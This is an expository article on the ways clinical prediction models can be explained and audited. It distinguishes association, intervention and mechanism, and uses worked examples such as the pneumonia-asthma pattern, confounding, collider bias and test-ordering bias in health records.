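# Associational and mechanistic explanation in clinical machine-learning models, and how such models are audited

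## Clinical prediction models and the questions an explanation can answer

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a diagnosis or a future outcome. A diagnostic model might estimate the chance that a woman with chest pain has a clot in her lung, while a prognostic model might estimate the chance that she will be back in hospital within thirty days. Doctors had such tools well before machine learning. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for studies of these models, lists well-known examples including the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, the Gail model for breast cancer and FRAX for bone fractures. Clinicians use prediction models mainly to support decisions, such as whether to order more tests or start a treatment. Researchers produce many of these models.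 In the first year of the covid-19 pandemic, they published at least 731 studies of models for that disease alone.

Many newer models are built with machine learning, in which a computer derives the formula from past examples instead of a person writing it. Most US hospitals now run predictive models inside their electronic record systems. These models use statistical patterns, and a pattern can be reliable without matching what causes an illness or how the body produces it. So when a doctor, patient or hospital review committee asks why a model gave a certain risk, the question is ambiguous, and an answer that is correct under one reading can be badly wrong under another.

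### From records to a risk estimate

Health record data are the diagnoses, tests, prescriptions, notes and bills that a hospital stores in the course of care, rather than for research. A blood test is in the record because a clinician thought it worth ordering, and a diagnosis code may be there because an insurer required one. The model's builders choose from these data the inputs, or features (also called predictors or covariates in medical papers), and the outcome to predict.

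Each past patient then supplies a pair: the features x, and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, describes training as fitting a function f to such pairs by making the error between its outputs and the recorded outcomes as small as possible. A common measure of that error is the log loss, summed over all patients:

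L = −Σ [ y ln f(x) + (1 − y) ln(1 − f(x)) ]

For a patient who died, only the first term counts. A predicted risk of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the total, while a predicted risk of 0.1 adds 2.30. The computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside f to reduce the total. The same total can be used to train a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers.

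Nothing in the formula refers to why anyone died. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) points out that training can reach its goal without any causal knowledge. People still need medical expertise to choose sensible features and a sensible outcome. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) observes that an algorithm can do the rest alone once those choices are made.

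### AUROC and calibration

Almost every study of a clinical model reports AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", as a measure of accuracy. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Suppose a model gave risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to three patients who later died, and 0.4 and 0.1 to two who lived. There are six possible pairs of one death and one survivor, and the patient who died had the higher predicted risk in all but one, the pair 0.3 and 0.4. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

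Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20 percent, about 20 of them should have the outcome. If 35 do, the model underestimates the risk for such patients, even if it ranks patients well by risk.

A model can rank patients well but estimate their risks poorly. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper reports an external validation, meaning a test on patients from another place or time, with 894 women recruited after the model's development data were complete. ADNEX ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but 434 of them had cancer, 23 percent more than the sum of the model's probabilities implied. The paper also points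 out that if every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, because the order of the patients would not change, but no woman would reach the 10 percent risk at which guidance often recommends more extensive surgery. Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUROC value, however high, is enough to call a model useful.

Both measures compare predictions only with recorded outcomes, so a model could have an AUROC of 0.91 whether it relies on a cause of the disease, an early symptom, or a hospital's habits in ordering tests.

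### Association, intervention and mechanism

A 72-year-old woman comes into hospital with bacterial pneumonia. Let Y be whether she dies within thirty days, and let X be whether she receives penicillin on the day she arrives.

An associational explanation reports which facts go together with an outcome and makes no claim about what causes what. Statisticians write this kind of relationship as P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y given that X is observed to have the value x. Suppose that in the hospital's records, 12 of every 100 similar patients who got penicillin on the first day died, compared with 6 of every 100 who did not get it that day. (The figures are invented.) These figures are a complete answer to the question of how often death goes with early penicillin, and they are good for forecasting. Someone who knew only that a patient had received penicillin on the first day should put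 that patient's risk of death at 12 percent.

Her doctor, however, wants to know what would happen to her with the drug and without it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that distinguishes the two questions. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone intervenes to set X to x. Pearl calls observing X "seeing" and setting it "doing". The 12 and the 6 do not answer the doctor's question, because doctors may have given penicillin sooner to the patients who looked sickest, which is an example of confounding. More generally, Pearl argues that passive observation alone cannot answer questions about intervention, however much data there is. Answering them requires either an experiment, such as a randomised trial that assigns the treatment by chance, or observational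 data combined with assumptions about what causes what. A causal explanation describes what would happen to the outcome if something were changed. When it gives a particular patient's risk under a stated treatment, it is called prediction under intervention.

Hernán and colleagues give a clear example of the gap between predicting an outcome and knowing how to change it. An algorithm that predicts death among people with heart failure may well identify a previous hospital stay as a useful sign, but nobody would conclude that refusing to admit these patients would save lives.

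Pearl distinguishes a further kind of question, the counterfactual, which looks back at a single case. If the woman receives penicillin and recovers, would she have recovered without it? Even a trial cannot answer that directly, because nobody can observe the same woman over the same month both with and without treatment. Hernán and colleagues use "counterfactual prediction" more broadly, to include the comparisons that Pearl counts as interventions.

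Penicillin disables enzymes that bacteria use to link up their cell walls. Growing bacteria then burst, the infection recedes, and the lungs can clear. This is a mechanistic explanation, an account of how parts and processes of the body produce an outcome. The standard philosophical treatment, *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. In the paper's example, a nerve cell releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, which changes that cell's electrical state. Place and timing also matter. For example, the molecules would not arrive if the cells were too far apart.

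Machamer and colleagues describe a mechanism as a chain, A → B → C, in which each arrow stands for a specific activity. If nobody can say what the activity is, the explanation has a gap. They remark that, strictly, pneumonia goes away because of what penicillin does, not because of penicillin itself. Other philosophers describe mechanisms as systems of interacting parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, writers in this tradition have mostly avoided defining mechanisms by strict necessary and sufficient conditions. The idea of parts, activities and organisation is precise enough for judging a clinical model.

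Causal and mechanistic explanations both concern what makes things happen, but a treatment's effect can be known when its mechanism is not. Doctors were curing pneumonia with penicillin in the 1940s, years before biochemists worked out what it does to the cell wall. A randomised trial in that decade could have estimated P(Y | do(X = x)), because random assignment does not depend on anyone understanding the drug. Knowing the mechanism does not establish the size of the effect either. Doctors could know that penicillin bursts bacteria in a dish without knowing how many 72-year-olds out of a hundred it saves. Some philosophers of medicine want evidence of both the effect and the mechanism before they accept a causal claim. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, trace this "duality of evidence" to Federica Russo and Jon Williamson.

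### Describing, predicting and explaining

*To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), by the statistician Galit Shmueli, is the best-known account of how the question asked of data shapes the resulting model. It separates three aims. Descriptive modelling summarises the structure of the data compactly, predictive modelling produces outputs for new cases, and explanatory modelling tests a causal theory. A single technique, such as regression, can serve any of these aims, so readers cannot infer the aim from the technique.

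Her argument starts from the difference between ideas and measurements. A theory might be that the severity of an infection causes death through some process F. The record doesn't contain severity itself, only temperature, breathing rate and a few blood results. An explanatory modeller wants the fitted function f to match F as closely as possible, in order to test the theory. A predictive modeller uses f only to predict new values of the outcome Y accurately, and it need not resemble F.

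The difference shows up in the arithmetic of error. For a new patient with features x, the expected squared error of a prediction splits into three parts:

expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x))

Var(Y) is the scatter that would remain even if the model were exactly right. Bias is error from giving the formula the wrong form. The last term is the variation in f̂, the function estimated from the data, that comes from having only a sample of patients. Explanatory modelling concentrates on bias, since a biased formula misstates the theory. Predictive modelling tries to keep the combined error low and will accept some bias to reduce this variation. Shmueli shows that the "wrong" model therefore sometimes predicts better than the correct one. For example, leaving out a genuine cause can improve the forecasts if its effect is small and there are too few data to estimate it precisely.

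The choice of features changes too. A predictor needs a good association with the outcome, decent data quality, and a value that is available when the prediction is made. A bacterial culture that comes back on the third day may help explain the woman's illness, but a model that runs at admission cannot use it.

Shmueli uses "explaining" to mean causal explanation. Hernán and colleagues, whose own scheme parallels hers, find the word somewhat misleading because a trial can measure an effect without explaining it, as in the penicillin case. When "explain" appears in this literature, it helps to check whether the writer means an effect or a mechanism.

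### Explaining the model and explaining the disease

It can also be unclear what an explanation is about. A model explanation describes how a model arrived at its output, not why the patient is ill. Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME, which divide a trained model's prediction among the input features, give model explanations.

Buijsman argues that such methods explain a mathematical object, so the relation between its input and output is, strictly, not causal. One can still ask what the output would have been for a different input. If the hospital trained a model on its records, changing the penicillin entry for the woman with pneumonia from "yes" to "no" might lower her predicted risk from 12 percent to 6. That would be true of the function, but anyone who took it as a claim about her body would conclude that she should be left untreated. Carriero and colleagues, who apply Shmueli's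 scheme to medical AI, class model explanations as description because they report patterns in the model's training data.

People ask for model explanations because many models are opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow the steps from input to output, either because there are too many or because the owner keeps them secret. One response to complexity is mechanistic interpretability, which *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes as reverse engineering. Researchers examine a neural network's weights (its stored numbers) and activations (the values that arise as it processes an input) to find out which parts carry out which computation. This work is mechanistic because it deals with parts, activities and organisation, but the mechanism is the network's. Researchers could trace every step by which a sepsis model computes its score and learn nothing about how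 an infection leads to organ failure. When a vendor describes a product as offering "mechanistic insight", a committee has to ask whether that means insight into the model or into the disease.

### Auditability

A committee can also examine a model without any explanation of its workings. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set in advance. A model is auditable if it leaves enough access and records for someone other than its maker to check what it does and did. Verma, Padh and Thelisson include documentation, traceable data and access to logs among the conditions for auditability. They distinguish auditability from explainability, but agree that a model people can understand is easier to audit. *AuditMAI* (2024) ties the definition of auditability more closely to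 the auditor's task, as the ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete audit questions.

An opaque model can meet that test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets the minimum for a meaningful audit at query access, which lets the auditor submit inputs and receive outputs without seeing inside the model. Without knowing how a sepsis model works, an auditor could submit the records of ten thousand past patients whose outcomes are known, compute the AUROC, and compare predicted with observed risk separately for men and women or for each hospital site.

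An auditor may also be unable to establish what score a readable model gave a particular patient. Suppose a risk score printed on a card gives two points for age over 65, one for a fast pulse and three for low blood pressure. Anyone can add up the points, but the hospital changed them last spring without recording the date, and its software displays the total without storing it. If a patient died and the family asked what score the night doctor saw, an auditor might be unable to tell them, even after reading the whole formula.

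## Tracing how records and training produce associations

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models estimated each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on real patients because of what they had seen in a different model.

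That model consisted of readable if-then rules. According to one, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the rule looked wrong. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors said the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to watch their breathing, so they may have sought help sooner. Early, aggressive treatment brought their death rate below the average. This explanation came from the doctors' knowledge of usual practice, and Caruana presents it as probable.

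A hospital that followed the rule might have sent home patients who were surviving because it admitted them. Since the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the neural networks surely had too. The researchers could have repaired that fault, but nobody could tell what other patterns like it the networks contained. The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

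### How treatment can make a danger look protective

To illustrate how the pattern arises, suppose that a hospital gives intensive care to 20 percent of its pneumonia patients without asthma and 90 percent of those with asthma.

| | Receive intensive care | Die under ordinary care | Die under intensive care | Die overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 20% | 12% | 6% | 10.8% |
| With asthma | 90% | 18% | 8% | 9.0% |

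The overall rates are weighted averages. Without asthma, the rate is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.8 percent. With asthma, it is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.0 percent. Patients with asthma do worse at each level of care, but they do better overall because so many of them get the better care.

A model that decides who should be admitted has to run before anyone knows what care the patient will get, so it can learn only the overall death rate for each group, not the rate at each level of care. Training then pushes it towards the misleading answer. If 90 of 1,000 patients with asthma died and the model gives each of the 1,000 a risk of 9 percent, they contribute about 303 to the log loss. If the hospital had instead given intensive care to only 20 percent of them, as it does for everyone else, and the death rates had stayed at 18 percent without intensive care and 8 percent with it, 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 8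 = 16 percent would have died. That figure is much closer to what a doctor deciding on admission needs, but predicting it would raise the loss to about 324, so training would move the prediction back towards 9 percent.

Intensive care is an intermediate here, a step on the path from asthma to survival. On these figures, the rule could even be causally correct for this hospital, since having asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's chance of dying there through the care it prompts. The mistake is to expect the pattern to hold after the hospital changes that care. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future costs would want the 9 percent figure, because it expects care to continue as before.

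Deleting asthma from the data does not solve the problem, as Caruana also warns, because other features can carry some of the same information. Wheezing, for example, was among the 46 features in the pneumonia data. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 percent had died. They fitted an additive model that displays the contribution of each feature as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that these patients too had received earlier and more aggressive care, but said that this needed investigation.

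### When and how often clinicians order tests

The pneumonia data also reflected decisions about what to measure and record. Most patients had no result for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that can build up when the kidneys are damaged, and the data set stored their missing values as 0. The additive model gave these patients a lower risk, which suggests that doctors typically did not order the test for people who looked well. Heart rate was 0 for 91 percent of patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because rates in that range were considered normal and entered as 0. A reader who did not know this would take the model's graph to mean that a heart rate of zero was safe.

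Health records document what happened and when, but not why, as Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) observe in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. A clinic may have to enter a diagnosis code for sleep apnoea to get paid for testing for it, so the code does not always mean that the patient has the condition. Staff also take measurements more often from sicker patients. The record usually omits the reason for a measurement, but a model can still use the fact that it was taken and when.

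Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information this provides. They studied 272 common laboratory tests and 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006. For each test, they compared two ways of predicting whether a patient would be alive three years later. One used the test result, and the other used the hour and day of the week of the order and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. All the models also included age, sex and race.

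Whether a test was ordered, regardless of its result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22 were associated with better survival and included cholesterol tests and others that doctors typically order at routine check-ups. For 174 tests, timing, results or both improved on predictions from age, sex and race, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these.

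The white blood cell count rises in many infections, yet patients with a normal count at 4 am had lower survival than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm. Three-year survival was 85.4 percent among patients with a normal count at 4 am, compared with 93.0 percent among those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4 percent among those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors generally see only sick patients at 4 am, so the time of the test helps predict survival, but moving a test to the afternoon would not improve a patient's chances.

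Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, so timing might add much less to a model that already included diagnoses and drugs. Some of the effect of the hour may be biological, since the levels of some substances in the blood vary over the day. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the effect. The researchers also note that a model built on such signals might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied the data, because routines differ between hospitals.

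The amount of data in a patient's record also depends on how ill the patient is, which affects who gets into a study. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, took 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and counted the days in the previous year on which each had a laboratory result or a medication order. They measured health using the rating from 1 (healthy) to 4 (severe disease that constantly threatens life) that an anaesthetist gives after seeing the patient, because it did not depend on how full the record was. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and other factors, patients rated 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients rated 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. A quarter of the patients had no laboratory results. Researchers often require a minimum amount of data for each patient to protect quality,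 and this also removes healthy people.

Builders can estimate how much of a model's performance could come from the testing pattern. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. The network predicts which of 162 complications, such as kidney disease, will newly appear in a patient's record within two years. Its average AUROC was 0.734 across the complications with enough cases. A comparison model that saw only the number of measurements and the period they covered, but not the results, reached 0.649, which is more than halfway from chance (0.5) to the full model's score.

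This does not mean that the full model gets half of its performance that way, because the test results and the testing pattern carry some of the same information. Lübberstedt and colleagues had limited the model's access to the pattern by using only routine tests, averaging repeats from the same day and filling in missing values. When they also shuffled which test's values went into which input, which leaves the overall intensity of testing unchanged, the AUROC fell to 0.57. They conclude that the model depends on the results and not on the decision to order tests. The shuffling is weaker evidence than the comparison model because it gives the network combinations of values that no patient has, and these could hide a real contribution from testing intensity.

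The researchers also checked the effect of tests that doctors order because they already suspect the diagnosis, by leaving out complications recorded within 90 days of the last blood test in the input. The AUROC hardly changed for deaths (0.696 against 0.697) but fell by 0.062 for bacterial infections. Much of the signal therefore appears well before the final work-up. However, the model receives no information about treatment, so the researchers cannot say whether a pattern comes from the cancer, other illnesses or the drugs.

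### Intermediates, colliders and confounders

With real records, nobody knows the full set of causes, so it is hard to prove that a model's explanation has misled anyone. Carriero and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating patients from causes that they had chosen themselves. They drew a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, for a model that diagnoses kidney disease in hospital patients:

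- smoking → hypertension → kidney disease
- age → kidney disease, and age → hospital admission ← kidney disease
- insulin prescription ← diabetes → kidney disease

The model received four features: smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. The researchers left out diabetes, as if nobody had recorded it. They simulated 20,000 patients and trained the model with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. On 100,000 further simulated patients, the model performed well by the usual standards, with an AUROC of 0.80 and good calibration. The researchers then used SHAP to measure how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Three of the four features gave a false picture of the causes.

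Smoking contributed least, although in the simulation it causes kidney disease. It does so only by causing hypertension, so once the model includes a patient's hypertension status, smoking adds little predictive information. Someone who concluded from the SHAP values that smoking does not matter for the kidneys would be wrong, and a patient who kept smoking as a result could be harmed. Including an intermediate such as hypertension can therefore make a cause look unimportant. Omitting one can also mislead, as in the pneumonia project, where the model did not include intensive care and a dangerous condition looked protective.

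The model predicted lower risks for older patients, although the simulation makes kidney disease more common with age. This happened because the data included only patients admitted to hospital, and admission is a collider, meaning a shared effect of two variables. Selecting patients by a collider creates an association between its causes or changes an existing one.

Suppose a hypothetical town has 1,000 older people, 100 of whom have kidney disease, and 1,000 younger people, 50 of whom have it. In both groups, 80 percent of people with kidney disease end up in hospital. Among people without it, 40 percent of the older group but only 4 percent of the younger group are in hospital for some other reason. The hospital then has 440 older patients, 80 of them with kidney disease, and 78 younger patients, 40 of them with kidney disease. Kidney disease is twice as common among older people in the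 town, but 18 percent of the older patients in the hospital have it, compared with 51 percent of the younger ones. This happens because younger people are rarely in hospital for other reasons, so those with kidney disease make up a larger share of the younger patients.

Carriero and colleagues conclude that the reversed effect of age accurately describes hospital patients and could help a model that will run only in similar hospitals. A model may therefore predict well even if one of its features points the "wrong" way. The reversed effect would probably mislead a clinic that used the same model to screen the general population.

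Insulin contributed most to the model's predictions, although in the simulation it has no effect on the kidneys. Diabetes is a confounder, a common cause of both insulin prescriptions and kidney disease, so the two occur together although neither causes the other. Because the data did not include diabetes, the model used insulin prescriptions as a stand-in. If the builders had recorded diabetes, insulin would probably have lost its importance. A doctor who stopped a patient's insulin to protect her kidneys would not prevent kidney disease and would probably make her health worse.

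The simulation shows that a good model can mislead in these ways, but not how often real models do, because the researchers chose the arrows to produce the effects. But they also had only a handful of variables and knew every arrow, while a hospital model may have hundreds of features and no agreed diagram. A readable model would not have avoided the problem either. In a logistic regression, the assumptions needed to read a weight as a causal effect usually hold for at most one feature, such as the treatment under study. Epidemiologists sometimes call reading all the weights as causal effects the "Table 2 fallacy".

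### Why a better fit does not reveal the cause

One might hope that a more powerful model or a much larger set of records would sort the causes from the stand-ins. An example with two variables shows why it would not. Suppose that a clinic has tested 100 patients for low vitamin D and for depression at the same visit, with these invented results:

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Low vitamin D | 30 | 20 |
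| Normal vitamin D | 10 | 40 |

Depression affects 60 percent of the patients with low vitamin D, 20 percent of those with normal levels, and 40 percent overall. At least three causal structures could produce these figures. Low vitamin D might cause depression, or depression might cause low vitamin D because depressed people stay indoors and get less sun. A chronic illness might also cause both. This would produce the same figures if half of the patients were ill, only the ill patients had low vitamin D, all of them had it, and depression affected 60 percent of the ill and 20 percent of the others.

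The clinic wants to know what would happen if it gave everyone supplements that brought their vitamin D to a normal level.

| Causal structure | Observed rate of depression, low / normal vitamin D | Rate if everyone had normal vitamin D |
|---|---|---|
| Low vitamin D causes depression | 60% / 20% | 20% |
| Depression causes low vitamin D | 60% / 20% | 40% |
| Chronic illness causes both | 60% / 20% | 40% |

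In Pearl's notation, the three structures have the same joint distribution P(X, Y), given by the probabilities of the four cells in the first table, but differ on P(Y | do(X = x)). A model that predicts depression from vitamin D gets its lowest log loss, about 58.7 over the 100 patients, by predicting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. This loss is the same whichever structure is true, so training, which works only by comparing losses, cannot distinguish between them.

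Data from a hundred million patients would not distinguish the three structures, because it would only confirm more precisely that the rates are 60 and 20 percent, which is consistent with all three. Pearl argues that a different measure of error would not help either, as long as training uses only the observed data.

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for neural networks. It defines a class of networks flexible enough to represent any causal system with finitely many possible states, including the effects of every intervention on it. Even when such a network matches the observations perfectly, it is almost never guaranteed to give the right answers about interventions. The systems for which a match on observations forces a match on interventions have "measure zero", which roughly means that a system picked at random has no chance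 of being one of them. More computing power or a more flexible network would therefore not solve the problem.

The clinic could answer its question with an experiment. If it gave supplements to half of its patients at random, neither their mood nor a chronic illness could influence who had normal vitamin D. A lower rate of depression in the treated half would then point to the first structure.

Researchers can instead make causal assumptions. If blood samples from years earlier show that low vitamin D came before the depression, then depression is unlikely to have caused it, though an undetected illness could still have caused both. If researchers have recorded chronic illness and assume that it is the only common cause, they can compare people with similar health, provided that each health group includes people with and without low vitamin D. The records alone cannot confirm that there is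 no other common cause, so researchers must judge this from knowledge of medicine and of how the clinic works. Once they have made these assumptions, more records make the estimate more precise.

### Generative models of whole health records

Some recent models are trained to continue a patient's history, much as a language model continues a text. Because they can generate a patient's future, an obvious experiment is to edit the history and see how the generated future changes. The models' developers say different things about such experiments.

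*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, a model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. Its average AUROC for the next diagnosis is about 0.76. The researchers caution against treating the time-ordered dependencies it learned as causal relationships that could be used to change someone's future health.

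The Delphi-2M paper's own analysis gives good reasons for this caution. UK Biobank combines self-reports, general practice records, hospital records and registries, but some participants lack some of these sources. Hospitals diagnose 93 percent of septicaemia cases, and Delphi-2M predicts a septicaemia rate eight times as high for people with any other hospital data as for people without it. Some of that difference may arise because people who have been in hospital are often sicker, but some of it probably reflects only whose hospital records reached the database.

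Recruitment also affected the data. People had to be alive to join, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. Mortality then seems to jump from zero when a person joins, and a model can wrongly link the jump to unrelated facts that staff recorded that day. Shmatko and colleagues also used SHAP to estimate how much each disease raises the predicted rate of each other disease, and found that the influence was often about equal in both directions. They trace this to the model's representation of diseases, which places diagnoses that occur close together in time near one another. Causes usually run in only one direction, as when diabetes damages the retina.

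The researchers also tested Delphi-2M, without retraining it, on 1.93 million people in Danish registries. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 on later UK Biobank data. This similar performance makes it less likely that most of the patterns are specific to one database, but it does not show that they are causal, since insulin prescriptions would be associated with kidney disease in Denmark too.

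Comet, a family of models described in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), draws on a data set of 118 million patient records. Patients needed at least two face-to-face visits within two years to be included, a data requirement of the kind Rusanov and colleagues studied. The paper leaves "what if" questions, such as what would happen if a patient started the diabetes drug metformin today, to future work. It also reports that for most of the 18 diagnoses examined, the largest model flagged more than a quarter of the eventual patients weeks before diagnosis. But it acknowledges that this analysis cannot show whether the model was ahead of the doctors or was picking up tests they had already begun to order.

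Other developers claim more for their models. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) describes a model that lets users change a patient's age or a blood result, such as creatinine (a marker of kidney function), and generate a new course of events. The paper calls the results counterfactual simulations and treats their clinically sensible patterns as a sign that such training can capture underlying physiology as well as treatment habits. The argument from equivalent structures applies here. Given a higher creatinine value, the model generates what usually happened to patients with high creatinine, including how their doctors treated them. The result could look sensible to a clinician and still be a poor guide to what would happen if this patient's kidneys got worse and nothing else about her were different.

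Comparison with randomised trials is a better test. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthFormer, a model trained on unusually detailed measurements of more than 15,000 people, from blood tests to sleep recordings. To simulate a treatment, the researchers add it to a person's history and have the model predict what follows. The model predicted the direction of the effect correctly in all 41 comparisons they took from published trials. In 30 of them, the predicted average fell within the trial's 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the trial's data.

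This is evidence that the model's associations often agree with causal effects for treatments like these. The 30 is more informative than the 41, because someone who guessed that each treatment does what doctors expect would probably also get most of the directions right. The comparisons cover only effects that trials had already measured, so a user would have to assume that the agreement carries over to treatments without a trial.

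In a separate trial of personalised diets, Lutsker and colleagues predicted how individual participants' measurements would change over six months. The average correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.39 when the model was given only measurements from before the diet began, which are all a doctor has when choosing a treatment. The correlation was 0.64 when the model was also given glucose readings, diet logs and interim measurements from those six months.

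*Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of models that simulate patients under different treatments, firmly distinguishes such simulation from causal inference. Interpreting the difference between two simulated futures as a treatment's effect requires assuming that treated and untreated patients were comparable, given what the record contains, and that patients of each kind sometimes received each treatment. If either assumption fails, the simulation reproduces the way doctors chose treatments in the past. In the asthma example, a model trained on data from hardly any patients with asthma under ordinary care would have little basis for predicting how they would do under that care.

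### Questions to ask about a surprising feature

In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues noticed that the risk of death rose suddenly at age 67 and again at 86. They suggest that many patients had retired by 67, which might have changed their insurance and how early they sought care. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the second jump may be due to chance, since the estimates at that age are less certain. A reviewer who finds such a pattern can discuss its possible sources with the model's builders and with clinicians who know how the hospital runs.

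- Does the pattern appear again when the builders train the model on a different sample of patients? If not, it may be chance, and there is nothing further to explain.
- How does the value get into the record? Someone should find out who enters it and for what purpose, and whether a blank or a zero means "normal", "not measured" or "not stored". If a test matters, the builders can check how well the model does when it knows only that a clinician ordered it, and at what hour.
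- What did clinicians do for patients with this feature? The asthma table is a useful template: the share of patients who got each level of care, and the outcomes at each level.
- Who is missing from the data? If both the feature and the outcome affect whether a person was admitted, tested or had enough records to qualify, the association may not exist outside the selected group.
- What unrecorded condition might the feature stand for, and could another feature be hiding its effect? Retraining with a suspected confounder or intermediate added or removed will often change the picture, as adding diabetes probably would have done for insulin.
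- Will people act on the prediction in a way that changes the pattern? A low predicted risk that depends on intensive care will be wrong for patients who lose intensive care because of it.
- If someone proposes to change the feature in order to help patients, what evidence is there apart from the model? A randomised trial would count, and so would an analysis that states its causal assumptions so that clinicians can dispute them. A high AUROC would not.

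## Deciding whether a use needs a mechanism or a reliable association

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a model that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate overnight. It did well in tests at three other hospitals, but nobody can explain how its inputs relate to what goes wrong in the body. The review committee can approve the model, approve it for some uses only, or refuse it until someone supplies an explanation. If the committee refuses a model that works, patients whom a warning would have saved may die. Patients may also die if the committee approves a model whose patterns don't hold on this hospital's wards, or one that staff misread as a guide to causes.

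Philosophers and doctors have argued about this choice for years. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend over time. They also object that many arguments for explanation assume the model decides alone, when a clinician could weigh its output with everything else known about the patient. The two sides often have different uses in mind, so a committee does better to consider each use separately.

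### London's case for tested accuracy

The best-known case for accepting opaque models is a 2019 article by the philosopher Alex John London in the Hastings Center Report. London argues that people expect experts to explain themselves because experts in some fields can. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand, because engineers have detailed and fairly complete models of loads and materials. Doctors rarely know the body that well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although the reason it works remains uncertain. London argues that if medicine does good without such explanations, their absence cannot by itself disqualify a model.

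London then argues that acting on plausible theories has often done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, and it took a series of trials to show that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those who took the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their makers usually had a theory of why they should work. London concludes that the results of rigorous tests are often more trustworthy than the theories meant to explain them.

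Finally, a less accurate test harms patients, because it misses more disease or sends more healthy people for needless procedures. Anyone who prefers a simpler model therefore has to show a benefit that makes up for this harm, and London calls a blanket preference for simplicity "a lethal prejudice". He adds that when a model is readable, people may be tempted to treat its associations as causes. He thinks the low predicted risk in the asthma example was correct for patients under usual care.

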